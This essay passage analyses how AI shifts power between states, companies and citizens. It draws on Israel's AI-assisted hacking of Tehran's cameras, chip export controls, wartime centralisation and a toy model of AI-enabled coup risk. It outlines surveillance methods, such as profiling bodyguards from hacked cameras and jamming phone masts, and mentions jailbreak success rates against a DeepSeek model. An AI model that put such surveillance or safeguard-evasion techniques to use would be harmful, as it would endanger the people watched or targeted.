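A company with the world's best AI still has offices, data centres and staff in some country, and that country's government can tax them, raid them or cut off their power. The East India Company had an army of some 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and governed much of India. The army gave it an advantage over Indian states, but did not protect it from the state that had chartered it. Parliament regulated the company, and the British government took over its rule of India in 1858.

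A lead gives an AI company some bargaining power if its government needs the best AI to compete with a foreign rival and no other supplier comes close. The US Department of War could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the department would have found it much harder to switch suppliers, but it would also have had a stronger reason to seize the company's models. Seizing them would be less useful if the department needed Anthropic's engineers to keep improving them, though that protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work.

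To resist its government by force, a company would need some way to stop soldiers from entering its data centres, such as its own armed machines or control of the army's software. A lead in hacking might give it that control, but a lead that only made its chatbot better would not.

A foreign government has less power over an AI company than the company's home government does. If a small country runs its tax office and hospitals on a model rented from abroad, the company can threaten to close the account, and the government can't send police to its data centres. The strength of that threat depends on how quickly the government could switch to another model. A government that can move to an open-weight model within a few weeks has little to fear from a company that is a year ahead. If moving would take two years, the company has a lot of power over the government even with a model no better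 than anyone else's.

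## How a leading state can reach into a rival's domestic control

A ruler who controls the population with older AI relies on foreign governments not to interfere. But a foreign government with better AI can break into the ruler's surveillance system, as Israel did to Iran's, and may learn more from it than the ruler does.

### The cameras in Tehran

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his offices near Pasteur Street in Tehran, at the start of a joint American and Israeli war on Iran. According to Financial Times reporting in The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), Israel had been hacking nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and sending the images to servers in Israel.

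One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Software compiled a file on each guard, listing his address, hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. Israel could then follow an official by following his guards. On the day of the strike, it also disrupted parts of about a dozen mobile phone masts nearby, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would find their phones busy.

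Older software could search video only for a few dozen things its makers had chosen in advance, such as a type of vehicle or a number plate. *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, describes newer tools that accept searches in ordinary language. An intelligence officer can search for two men handing over a bag, or a car that has passed the same spot several times. Such tools typically use a model to turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, then find the clips whose numbers best match those of the search. They improved greatly around 2023 and again around 2025.

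Israel had millions of hours of footage. Watching one million hours would take 500 analysts a year, if each watched 2,000 hours.

The strike depended on more than the cameras, which were one of hundreds of sources of intelligence. The CIA had a human source whose information about the meeting was more definite. Khamenei also had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached, according to one person the Financial Times interviewed, but he was in neither. Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, and Israeli officials have reason to make their intelligence services look all-knowing. The Associated Press separately reported, citing two anonymous sources, that hacked cameras had helped in planning the attack.

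Israel also hacked, in real time, the new cameras that Iran installed to watch protesters in December 2025. It used them to learn who belonged to the Basij, a volunteer militia that helps suppress unrest. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, many members stopped wearing their camouflage jackets, but Israel could still identify them from traffic and dashboard cameras, number plates and drone footage.

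Informants also told Israel where some checkpoints were, according to a Reuters report carried by L'Orient Today, *Israel targets Iranian checkpoints using tip-offs from informants* (2026). Other Iranians posted the locations online and tagged the Israeli military's Persian-language account, according to AP's *Israel strikes Iran’s feared Basij from commanders down to street level*. It is therefore unclear how many checkpoints Israel found using AI.

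### What Iran could do with Israel's cameras

Iran also hacked Israeli cameras but got less out of them because it could not analyse a continuous stream of images, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The hacks were still of some use. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that Iranian hackers got into a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025. They also used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis.

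Israel's better AI mattered most for jobs like finding an unknown driver in footage from thousands of cameras, because that takes software that can search all of it. One person with one camera can watch a building the hackers have already chosen. Israel's advantage also depended on aircraft and missiles that could hit what the cameras found.

Israel may not keep its lead in searching video for long. Conntour, a Tel Aviv company with 15 employees, sells software for searching video with text queries to customers including Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry. Chinese purchasing records show that China is buying similar tools. If Iran gets one, it will be able to make better use of the Israeli cameras it hacks.

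Iran would still have to keep intruders out of its own cameras, and the attackers keep improving. Security researcher Matt Brown explains in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that governments usually keep their cameras on private networks, but these cameras may not even ask for a password, because the designers assumed that no intruder would get that far. An intelligence agency can also buy the same model of camera and take it apart to look for flaws.

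Some cameras now analyse faces themselves and send the results along with the video. If police used such cameras to enforce a dress code, an intruder would get the same information they do.

A target who avoids electronic devices is much harder to find. Israel searched Gaza for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar for a year, partly with software that tried to recognise his walk. Soldiers killed him in what the military called a chance encounter, and a drone that filmed his last moments did not identify him behind his goggles and scarf. But hiding like this makes it harder for a head of state to govern.

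### Iran's government after Khamenei

Within ten days Iran had a new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The strike had injured him and killed his wife and son. He has not appeared in public since, and communicates only in writing or through deputies (Azizi, 2026, *Tehran Games*). In August he appointed Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, to run the national security council. Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, thinks Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power.

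The United States and Israel also attacked the forces that control Iran's population. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he wanted to create the conditions for Iranians to overthrow their government. ACLED, which monitors armed conflicts, recorded more than 900 American and Israeli strikes in roughly the first two weeks of the war. At least 30 per cent hit places linked to domestic control, including police stations, Basij bases and intelligence offices.

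Human rights groups estimated that the strikes had killed about 4,000 security personnel. Iran's internal security services employ hundreds of thousands of people, so even if the total is only 200,000, the strikes killed about 2 per cent of them. The survivors moved into schools, mosques and sports centres. Azizi told AP that Basij units mostly operate on their own, so killing their top commander was unlikely to disrupt them much.

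No uprising followed. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) reports more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests and at least 39 political executions between the start of the war and late May. The government also cut most people off from the global internet for 88 days. By November, courts had sentenced to death at least 121 people arrested over the January protests, according to a rights group cited in Rad's *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (2026).

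Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on interviews with more than 75 people, including human rights experts and lawyers, describes the fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians said that people who might have protested were too frightened. The government had already killed thousands of protesters in January, before the war, but the war gave officials a new accusation. They could now charge someone who filmed bomb damage with helping the enemy.

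Killing a leader requires locating one person for a few minutes, but to end the government's control of the population, the United States and Israel would have had to make a large share of its enforcers stop obeying or persuade enough people to face them. The strikes also killed many of the men who ran Iran's security forces, but others replaced them. These successors might have stayed loyal because they could lose their freedom or their lives if the government fell. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, another reason to stay loyal is that a general who takes power during a war also has to fight the enemy.

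Foreign help added directly to the population's strength in the earlier example, but bombing does not seem to have strengthened Iran's population much. It may even have made it easier for the government to punish dissent. This is only one case, and the government may yet suffer from its losses. The American naval blockade still limits Iran's oil exports.

Iran also relied mainly on people to enforce its orders. Foreign hackers can identify militia members but can't disable them remotely. If Iran had policed Tehran with robots, Israel might have been able to disable them all or turn them against the government. Rulers who replace their enforcers with machines may therefore need much better defences against foreign hackers than Iran had.

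### How Russia and India responded

After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of the surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times. The system is separate from the cameras that watch Moscow's public. One of the two people said engineers turned it back on after trying to cut it off completely from the internet.

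On 26 May Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, Russia's main security service, told regional security chiefs that software "backdoors" in Tehran's cameras had helped the attackers locate Iranian officials. He called the killings a clear warning. A Ukrainian hacker claimed that people still regularly broke into cameras near the Kremlin, but would not say whether Ukraine could search the footage at scale.

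Mobile internet blackouts also began in central Moscow within days of Khamenei's death. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) mentions speculation that the government was testing the capital's surveillance system for weaknesses, but says the true reasons are unclear. Officials cited security, probably because Ukrainian drones can navigate using mobile networks. The blackouts also fit a longer effort to control what Russians read online.

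India introduced the rules behind its ban on Chinese cameras in April 2024, before the reports of the Tehran hack, according to The Pioneer's *CCTV norms tightened, Chinese companies hit*. The Financial Times noted that the ban's deadline, 1 April 2026, came a month after those reports. But the government had already banned sales of uncertified cameras from April 2025 and given shops until 31 March 2026 to sell their old stock, according to PTI's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026).

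The ban formally covers any internet-connected camera that has not passed India's tests, which include checks for unauthorised remote access. Camera sellers say that no Chinese company has passed. India's rules therefore responded to the risk later seen in Tehran. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) describes allegations from March that Pakistan's intelligence service had used cheap Chinese-made cameras to spy in northern India.

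A ban on new sales leaves existing cameras on the streets. Replacing the supplier doesn't keep out a good hacker, but it does remove the risk that the company that made or maintains the cameras will let its own government use them.

### Other ways to interfere

Many ways of interfering depend on controlling a supply or a connection, and don't require the outsider to have better AI.

| Method | Whether it takes better AI | Documented by December 2026 |
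|---|---|---|
| Hacking cameras and searching the footage | Yes, for a large network | Yes, in Iran |
| Tampering with equipment before delivery | No | Yes for pagers, only suspected for cameras |
| Withdrawing a model or cloud service | Only if substitutes are too weak | Yes |
| Refusing to sell chips | Only if rivals' chips are too few or too weak | Yes |
| Switching off chips remotely | No, but the chips need a hidden or agreed switch | No |
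| Giving dissidents internet access | No | Yes |

In 2024 Israeli agents used shell companies to sell pagers and walkie-talkies packed with explosives to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. An intelligence service could use the same method to sell a police force cameras with a hidden way in.

Companies have already withdrawn services used for surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the newspaper's first story.

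A government can also force a company to withdraw a model. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Anton Leicht said that Claude Fable 5 was then unavailable in every market, including the United States, after the US government restricted its export. The restriction wasn't aimed at any country's police, and Anthropic's models later returned to the market, but it showed how quickly a customer could lose access to a frontier model.

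*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that countries relying on foreign AI could have their data stolen, get worse service or be cut off completely, though it doesn't document a case of each. An open-weight model avoids most of these risks, but a government still needs chips to run it.

The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, but the controls have gaps. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, since the law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. The House passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

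Remotely disabling a rival's chips would be more drastic than refusing to sell them. A manufacturer could in principle build chips that stop working without regular permission, but there is no documented case of anyone using this method to interfere with a government's AI. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in one of its chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches. If a supplier did use a kill switch, its other customers would have good reason to buy elsewhere.

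Outsiders can also help a ruler's opponents directly. Starlink, an American satellite internet service, was one of the few ways for Iranians to reach the global internet during the shutdowns. It kept some people connected, though not enough to start an uprising. The authorities seized hundreds of Starlink terminals and said that using one could carry the death penalty. Police also used online activity to identify people who got round the blocks and sent them messages, which Amnesty International reviewed. Foreign help can therefore make it easier for a government to present its critics as spies.

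### Whether a democratic lead would limit repression elsewhere

Some people in democracies argue that their countries must stay ahead in AI to prevent repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case, arguing that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. If China's Communist Party led in AI, it could repress people on a far greater scale and sell the tools for it to other governments.

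Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to enforce chip controls more strictly and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. It estimates that these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from these policies, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China gets models comparable to America's 2028 releases only in 2029 or 2030. If a particular level of AI is enough to automate repression, that lead would delay the automation by a year or two but not prevent it. The current lag is about three to eight months, so Anthropic's policies would add four to 21 months to it.

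A lead would also do little about existing surveillance, because holding back next year's models would not take away the tools already in use. Anthropic's own examples include face recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang, for which police didn't need today's best models. Chinese police have since used open-weight models to monitor critics.

Anthropic's less hopeful scenario also suggests why a lead might not stop exports. In it, Chinese companies build data centres around the world with older chips and second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. A foreign interior ministry could use them to read messages even if American models were two years ahead.

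The best reply is that replacing soldiers and police takes much stronger AI than watching people does. No machine can yet arrest someone reliably or hold a city. For a while, a lead in AI might therefore keep a rival government dependent on soldiers who could refuse to fire, even if that government already watches everyone. Chip controls may also do more to limit this kind of replacement than to limit surveillance, because replacing large numbers of officials and workers would take far more computing power than reading their messages. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces will have 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

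How much a delay matters depends on what might happen during it. Suppose that 50 governments each have a 3 per cent chance a year of falling because their soldiers refuse orders, and that AI will eventually remove this chance. If that AI arrived a year later, one or two more of them would fall, on average. That could change the lives of millions of people, but most of the 50 governments would survive.

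The delay might also be shorter than the lead in models. A robot police force needs factories as well as good AI, and China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If building reliable robots is the slowest step, China could automate its police before the United States could, even with somewhat weaker models.

Anthropic also expects the most widely used AI systems to reflect democratic values, which would make it harder for authoritarian governments to use them against people's rights. The evidence is mixed. In tests Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But Martorell and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Chinese models in how often they refuse to help people gain power.

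A lead would matter more if the United States used it to bargain with Beijing. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. But it doesn't propose asking the Chinese government to limit its use of AI against its own citizens, so those citizens might gain nothing from the bargain.

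## How rivalry abroad centralises power at home

Trying to stay ahead of a rival can change who holds power at home. A government in an AI race has reasons to keep its work secret, claim emergency powers, gather researchers and chips into one project, and automate its army quickly. All of these steps would also help a leader who wanted to control the population.

Rivalry between states also gives governments better AI than domestic control requires. A government that wanted only to read its citizens' messages could use a year-old model and might never pay for anything better. A government trying to beat a rival's hackers and drones buys the best AI it can get, which also passes the thresholds for domestic control, and it keeps that AI if the rivalry ends.

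### Powers that outlast a threat

In August 1911, during a scare about German spies, the British House of Commons passed an Official Secrets Act in a single afternoon. One section made it a crime for officials to reveal almost any government information without permission. The German Empire collapsed seven years later, but the section stayed in force until 1989. In 1985 the government used it to prosecute Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent a member of parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The jury acquitted him.

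Governments have also turned foreign-intelligence tools on their own citizens. Between 1967 and 1973 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which exists to intercept foreign communications, kept a watch list that included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and two sitting senators. The agency already had the equipment, so it only had to add their names. Congress later investigated, and in 1978 it required the government to get warrants from a special court for this kind of spying, which shows that such powers can be cut back.

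The historian and sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war built much of the modern state. In Friedberg's summary (*In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, 2000), rulers in early modern Europe needed larger armies to survive, the armies needed taxes and recruits, and raising those required officials and firmer control of the territory.

In Brandenburg, the assembly of nobles and towns granted its ruler, Frederick William, money for an army in 1653. After war broke out two years later, he collected taxes without the assembly's consent, and it never regained control over taxation. War had the opposite effect in England, where kings after 1688 needed Parliament's approval for the taxes and loans that paid for wars against France, so Parliament met every year. War strengthened an assembly when the ruler needed its consent to raise money, and a ruler with enough income from AI might not need anyone's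 consent.

In *The Garrison State*, Lasswell (1941) imagined that constant danger could lead soldiers, or "specialists on violence", to replace businessmen as the most powerful people in society. Elections would give way to votes that only displayed agreement, and rulers would use war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods. Lasswell called this future probable but not inevitable.

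Even Lasswell's rulers had to look after most people, because unhappy workers could easily sabotage an assembly line. He expected the rulers to even out incomes somewhat to keep up morale. But he thought unskilled manual workers would fare much worse, because machines were making them less useful in both factories and war. Drago and Laine fear that AI could make most people less useful too.

### Testing the effect of foreign threats

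Many scholars assumed that foreign threats centralise power, but few had explained how or shown that it happens in all kinds of states. In *Outside-In*, Gibler (2010) proposed that a threat from another state to a country's home territory gives the opposition strong reasons to support the leader, even in a dictatorship. In his account, the leader then uses that support to reduce the number of veto players, the people or institutions that can block a change of policy. Gibler found that disputes over home territory affect domestic politics differently from other international conflicts.

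Suppose a president needs two chambers of parliament and a court to approve any new security law. During a border crisis, the opposition agrees to abolish one chamber. The president needed the opposition's support only once, but restoring the chamber will probably require the president's agreement.

Gibler's later book, *The Territorial Peace*, argued that researchers who counted only wars had missed much of the effect, because leaders centralise power in anticipation of war. He therefore also counted neighbours' military build-ups, territorial claims and past conflicts. Fear of invasion makes people look to the leader for protection, and the larger army gives the leader more force to use at home. Gibler treats Pakistan, with its army-backed governments, as the typical case and India, its rival over Kashmir, as a rare exception.

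Other research mostly supports him. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, studied all democracies with land neighbours from 1946 to 2016 and found that those under high territorial threat collapsed at higher rates. *Individual Level Expectations of Executive Authority under Territorial Threat* reports that people under such threat are more likely to support leaders with few constraints, because they see checks and balances as obstacles to security.

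Under foreign threat, voters may keep their choice of government while parliament loses its veto over sending troops on missions. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* covers 49 democracies between 1989 and 2004. When threat was high, parliaments were less likely to have that veto, but elections did not necessarily become less competitive.

These studies can't easily show whether rivalry or centralised power came first. An unpopular dictatorship may start a territorial dispute to win support, as Argentina's generals did when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. They lost the war and then fell from power. Public support in a crisis can also fade before a leader makes much use of it, as it did for Winston Churchill, who lost an election less than three months after Germany surrendered.

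The results are also hard to apply to AI, because the United States and China share no border and few Americans expect Chinese troops to invade. By Gibler's reasoning, their rivalry should centralise power less than the one between India and Pakistan. That could change if a cyberattack cut off a city's electricity and made the danger feel as close as an army at the border. Otherwise the pressure to centralise would come mainly through officials and companies, who can agree to secrecy or a military contract without public enthusiasm.

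A foreign threat doesn't always strengthen a dictatorship. In *Danger all Along*, Åsblad (2022) studied autocracies between 1960 and 2009. When neighbours built up their armies, only rulers who shared power through bodies such as a legislature or party leadership responded by building more capable states. In the other autocracies, the ruler's allies feared that a stronger state would be turned against them, and the ruler feared that competent officials would help a rival. AI could ease the ruler's fear by doing some of the officials' work, but it would give the allies more reason to worry.

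Where states do become more capable, they can use that capability at home. According to Gibler and Miller, in *External Threats, State Capacity, and Civil War*, countries that have faced serious external threats are more likely to be able to deal with domestic ones, and states that can deter or repress dissent have fewer civil wars. This partly benefits their citizens, since civil wars kill many people, but a state can also use the capacity that defeats rebels to silence critics.

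### Mass armies and the vote

War can give ordinary people more leverage when a government needs millions of them to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to find out when governments needed that many soldiers. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved.

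Railways first played a major part in a war in 1859. Great powers at war after that date had about two million more soldiers on average than those before it, and the share of their population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. In the eighteenth century that share had averaged 1.6 per cent. After 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely, the share fell by about two points. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference across the 13 countries studied.

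The evidence for the fall of mass armies is weaker than the evidence for their rise. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Onorato and colleagues measured the size of armies but did not test whether large armies led to more people getting the vote. They found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people, which could mean that people fight more willingly for a government they can choose.

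Individual cases support a link between military service and votes. In Sweden, which stayed out of the wars of the time, campaigners used the extension of conscription in 1901 to demand "one man, one gun, one vote", and a 1909 reform gave most men the vote. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

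Governments can also give soldiers money instead of votes. After Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government then relied mainly on large payments to recruits. It had to respond to people's unwillingness to fight, but it didn't have to give them any say in the war.

War has centralised power in Ukraine, but it has also made the state need its citizens. Martial law has prevented elections since 2022, and in the first months of the war the government merged the main television channels' news into one broadcast. In July 2025 parliament put two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day. Thousands of people protested, including veterans, and European officials objected. Nine days after passing the law, parliament restored the agencies' independence.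 Because Ukraine also depended on foreign money, the case doesn't show how much the citizens' leverage would have achieved alone.

Automated armies would further reduce governments' need for soldiers. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011 without taking away anyone's vote, so this might not harm democracy. But both governments still needed workers, taxpayers and human soldiers who could refuse an order. No country has tested whether voting rights would last if its government needed none of them.

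### How the United States avoided a garrison state

Friedberg studied how the United States prepared for war between 1945 and about 1961. Serious proposals on taxation, conscription, arms production, military research and support for industry would have given Washington far more control over society. Congress, for example, refused to adopt President Harry Truman's plan for universal military training. He attributes such outcomes to the separation of powers and to a widespread belief, which many senior officials shared, that government should be limited.

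In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, citing the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so.

Friedberg discusses Stephen Krasner's alternative explanation, that nuclear weapons let a fairly weak government have formidable armed forces, so Washington didn't need to demand as much from its people. Friedberg replies that several other nuclear strategies had powerful supporters and would have required a far stronger state, so technology did not determine the outcome.

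The disagreement matters for AI because automated weapons could also let a government be strong abroad while demanding less from its people. If Krasner is right, these weapons might spare a country conscription and heavy wartime taxes, but might also reduce its people's leverage over the government. If Friedberg is right, the outcome depends on institutions and beliefs, which can restrain a government with an automated army only if it still obeys courts and legislatures.

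### What the United States has built

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Mateusz argued in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis that such a programme could start the race the commission wanted to win. The essay cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that China was trying to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

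The original Manhattan Project concentrated power in very few hands. The army ran it, and most of the about 130,000 people it employed at its peak didn't know what they were making. Even Truman didn't learn its purpose until after he became president in April 1945.

The recent American projects are much less centralised. Stargate, announced in January 2025, is a private plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Genesis gives the department more control over public data, but the leading companies still own and train the frontier models. Power over those models is concentrated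 in a few companies mainly because training costs so much.

The language of mobilisation has become stronger. AEI's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* quotes the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which calls for "nothing short of a national mobilization" like those of the world wars and the Cold War. A strategy document doesn't transfer power by itself. Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic came closer to doing so, but he didn't carry it out.

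The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November 2026, reported by DefenseScoop, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. The command would take over some authority from several offices, but none has been transferred yet. If drones stopped needing crews, a single command could hold the kind of concentrated control that Forethought warns against.

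A security concern can quickly narrow access to knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

In their joint statement of 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not name any algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

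Fewer people therefore understand the weaknesses than if the labs had published them. There are good reasons for this, since publishing an attack before people can protect themselves would help criminals. But a method for reading a foreign army's protected messages would also work on citizens' messages. The public knows that the weaknesses exist, and the British government has been briefed, so the NSA and the labs do not fully control the information. The reported request does not show that the NSA gained control over the labs' research.

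Around 1980, NSA director Bobby Inman warned that published work on cryptography could harm national security, and some university researchers agreed to let the agency see their papers before publication. The arrangement was voluntary, and open research kept growing. The agency may find it easier to limit research now if only a few companies have the AI models that can do it.

### China's plans and laws

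In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A 2025 policy called AI Plus aims to spread AI through industry, public services and government. Neither policy put all AI development into a single project, and dozens of Chinese groups still build models. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Communist Party seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI, not in a race for world domination.

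Chinese law controls the public's access to AI more tightly than it controls research. Rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules exempt AI that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China. This gives the internet regulator power over what citizens can use, while leaving researchers freer to compete with American companies.

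The Chinese Communist Party has power over the country's researchers. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which gave party leaders more direct control over science policy.

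In this case power did move to fewer people, and competition with the United States was part of the reason, though probably not the main one. Xi Jinping had been concentrating power for a decade by then, and China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. How much this centralises power will depend on what the laws say and who enforces them.

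### Whether rivalry punishes closed regimes

Friedberg argues that limits on the state helped the United States win the Cold War by preventing the worst excesses of central control, which kept the economy inventive and helped maintain public support for a long competition. Friedberg adds that liberal democracies have beaten a series of less democratic challengers over several centuries. If this is right, a government that centralises too much in response to a rivalry will tend to lose it.

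A closed regime can protect the few scientists its rivalry depends on and go on controlling everyone else. In 1948 Joseph Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Geneticists lost their jobs, and Soviet biology fell years behind. But Soviet physicists, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Stalin also reportedly dropped plans for a campaign against modern physics because he needed the bomb. China's exemption for AI that isn't offered to the public follows a similar logic.

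If centralising power weakens a state against its rivals, the consequences can take a long time to arrive. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for more than four decades before it broke up, and its citizens lived under one-party rule throughout. AI that could do most of the research would further weaken the pressure to reform.

### One project or several

Forethought considers AI-enabled coups significantly more likely if only one project develops frontier AI. That project's leaders would have exclusive access to the best models, and a head of state would need to capture one organisation instead of several. But competing projects may rush, because each fears that pausing for safety tests would let another get ahead.

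The ratio formula can show how much the number of projects might matter. As an invented example, suppose a country's AI projects have a total strength of 4, divided equally among them, and the rest of the state has a strength of 1. Each project's head has a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup, and m is 2.

| Number of projects | Overall coup risk if the other projects resist | Overall coup risk if they stand aside |
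|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Having four projects cuts the risk of a coup by about three-quarters if the other projects resist, but doubles it if they stand aside, because more people might attempt one. Several companies therefore protect a country only if they are willing and able to act against one another. They also offer less protection against a president who can put pressure on all of them at once.

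Merging a country's leading AI companies into a single project could reduce the pressure to rush that comes from domestic competition. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese company is six months behind the leader. If the leading company pauses for two months to test its model, it loses first place to an American rival. A merged project could pause for nearly six months and still be ahead of China.

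However, the merger might alarm China's government into starting a similar project, and both sides might then cut corners on safety. Mateusz also warns that such a race could leave power with a small ruling group and erode the democracy it was supposed to protect. A law requiring every American company to complete the same tests before training or releasing a stronger model would remove much of the domestic pressure without a merger, though it would not stop a foreign rival from catching up.

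Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and to make any single project resistant to coups from the start. In 1946, after the bomb had been built and used, Congress transferred the Manhattan Project's work from the army to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to oversee it. A project whose AI could help its leaders stage a coup would need such oversight before the AI was finished.
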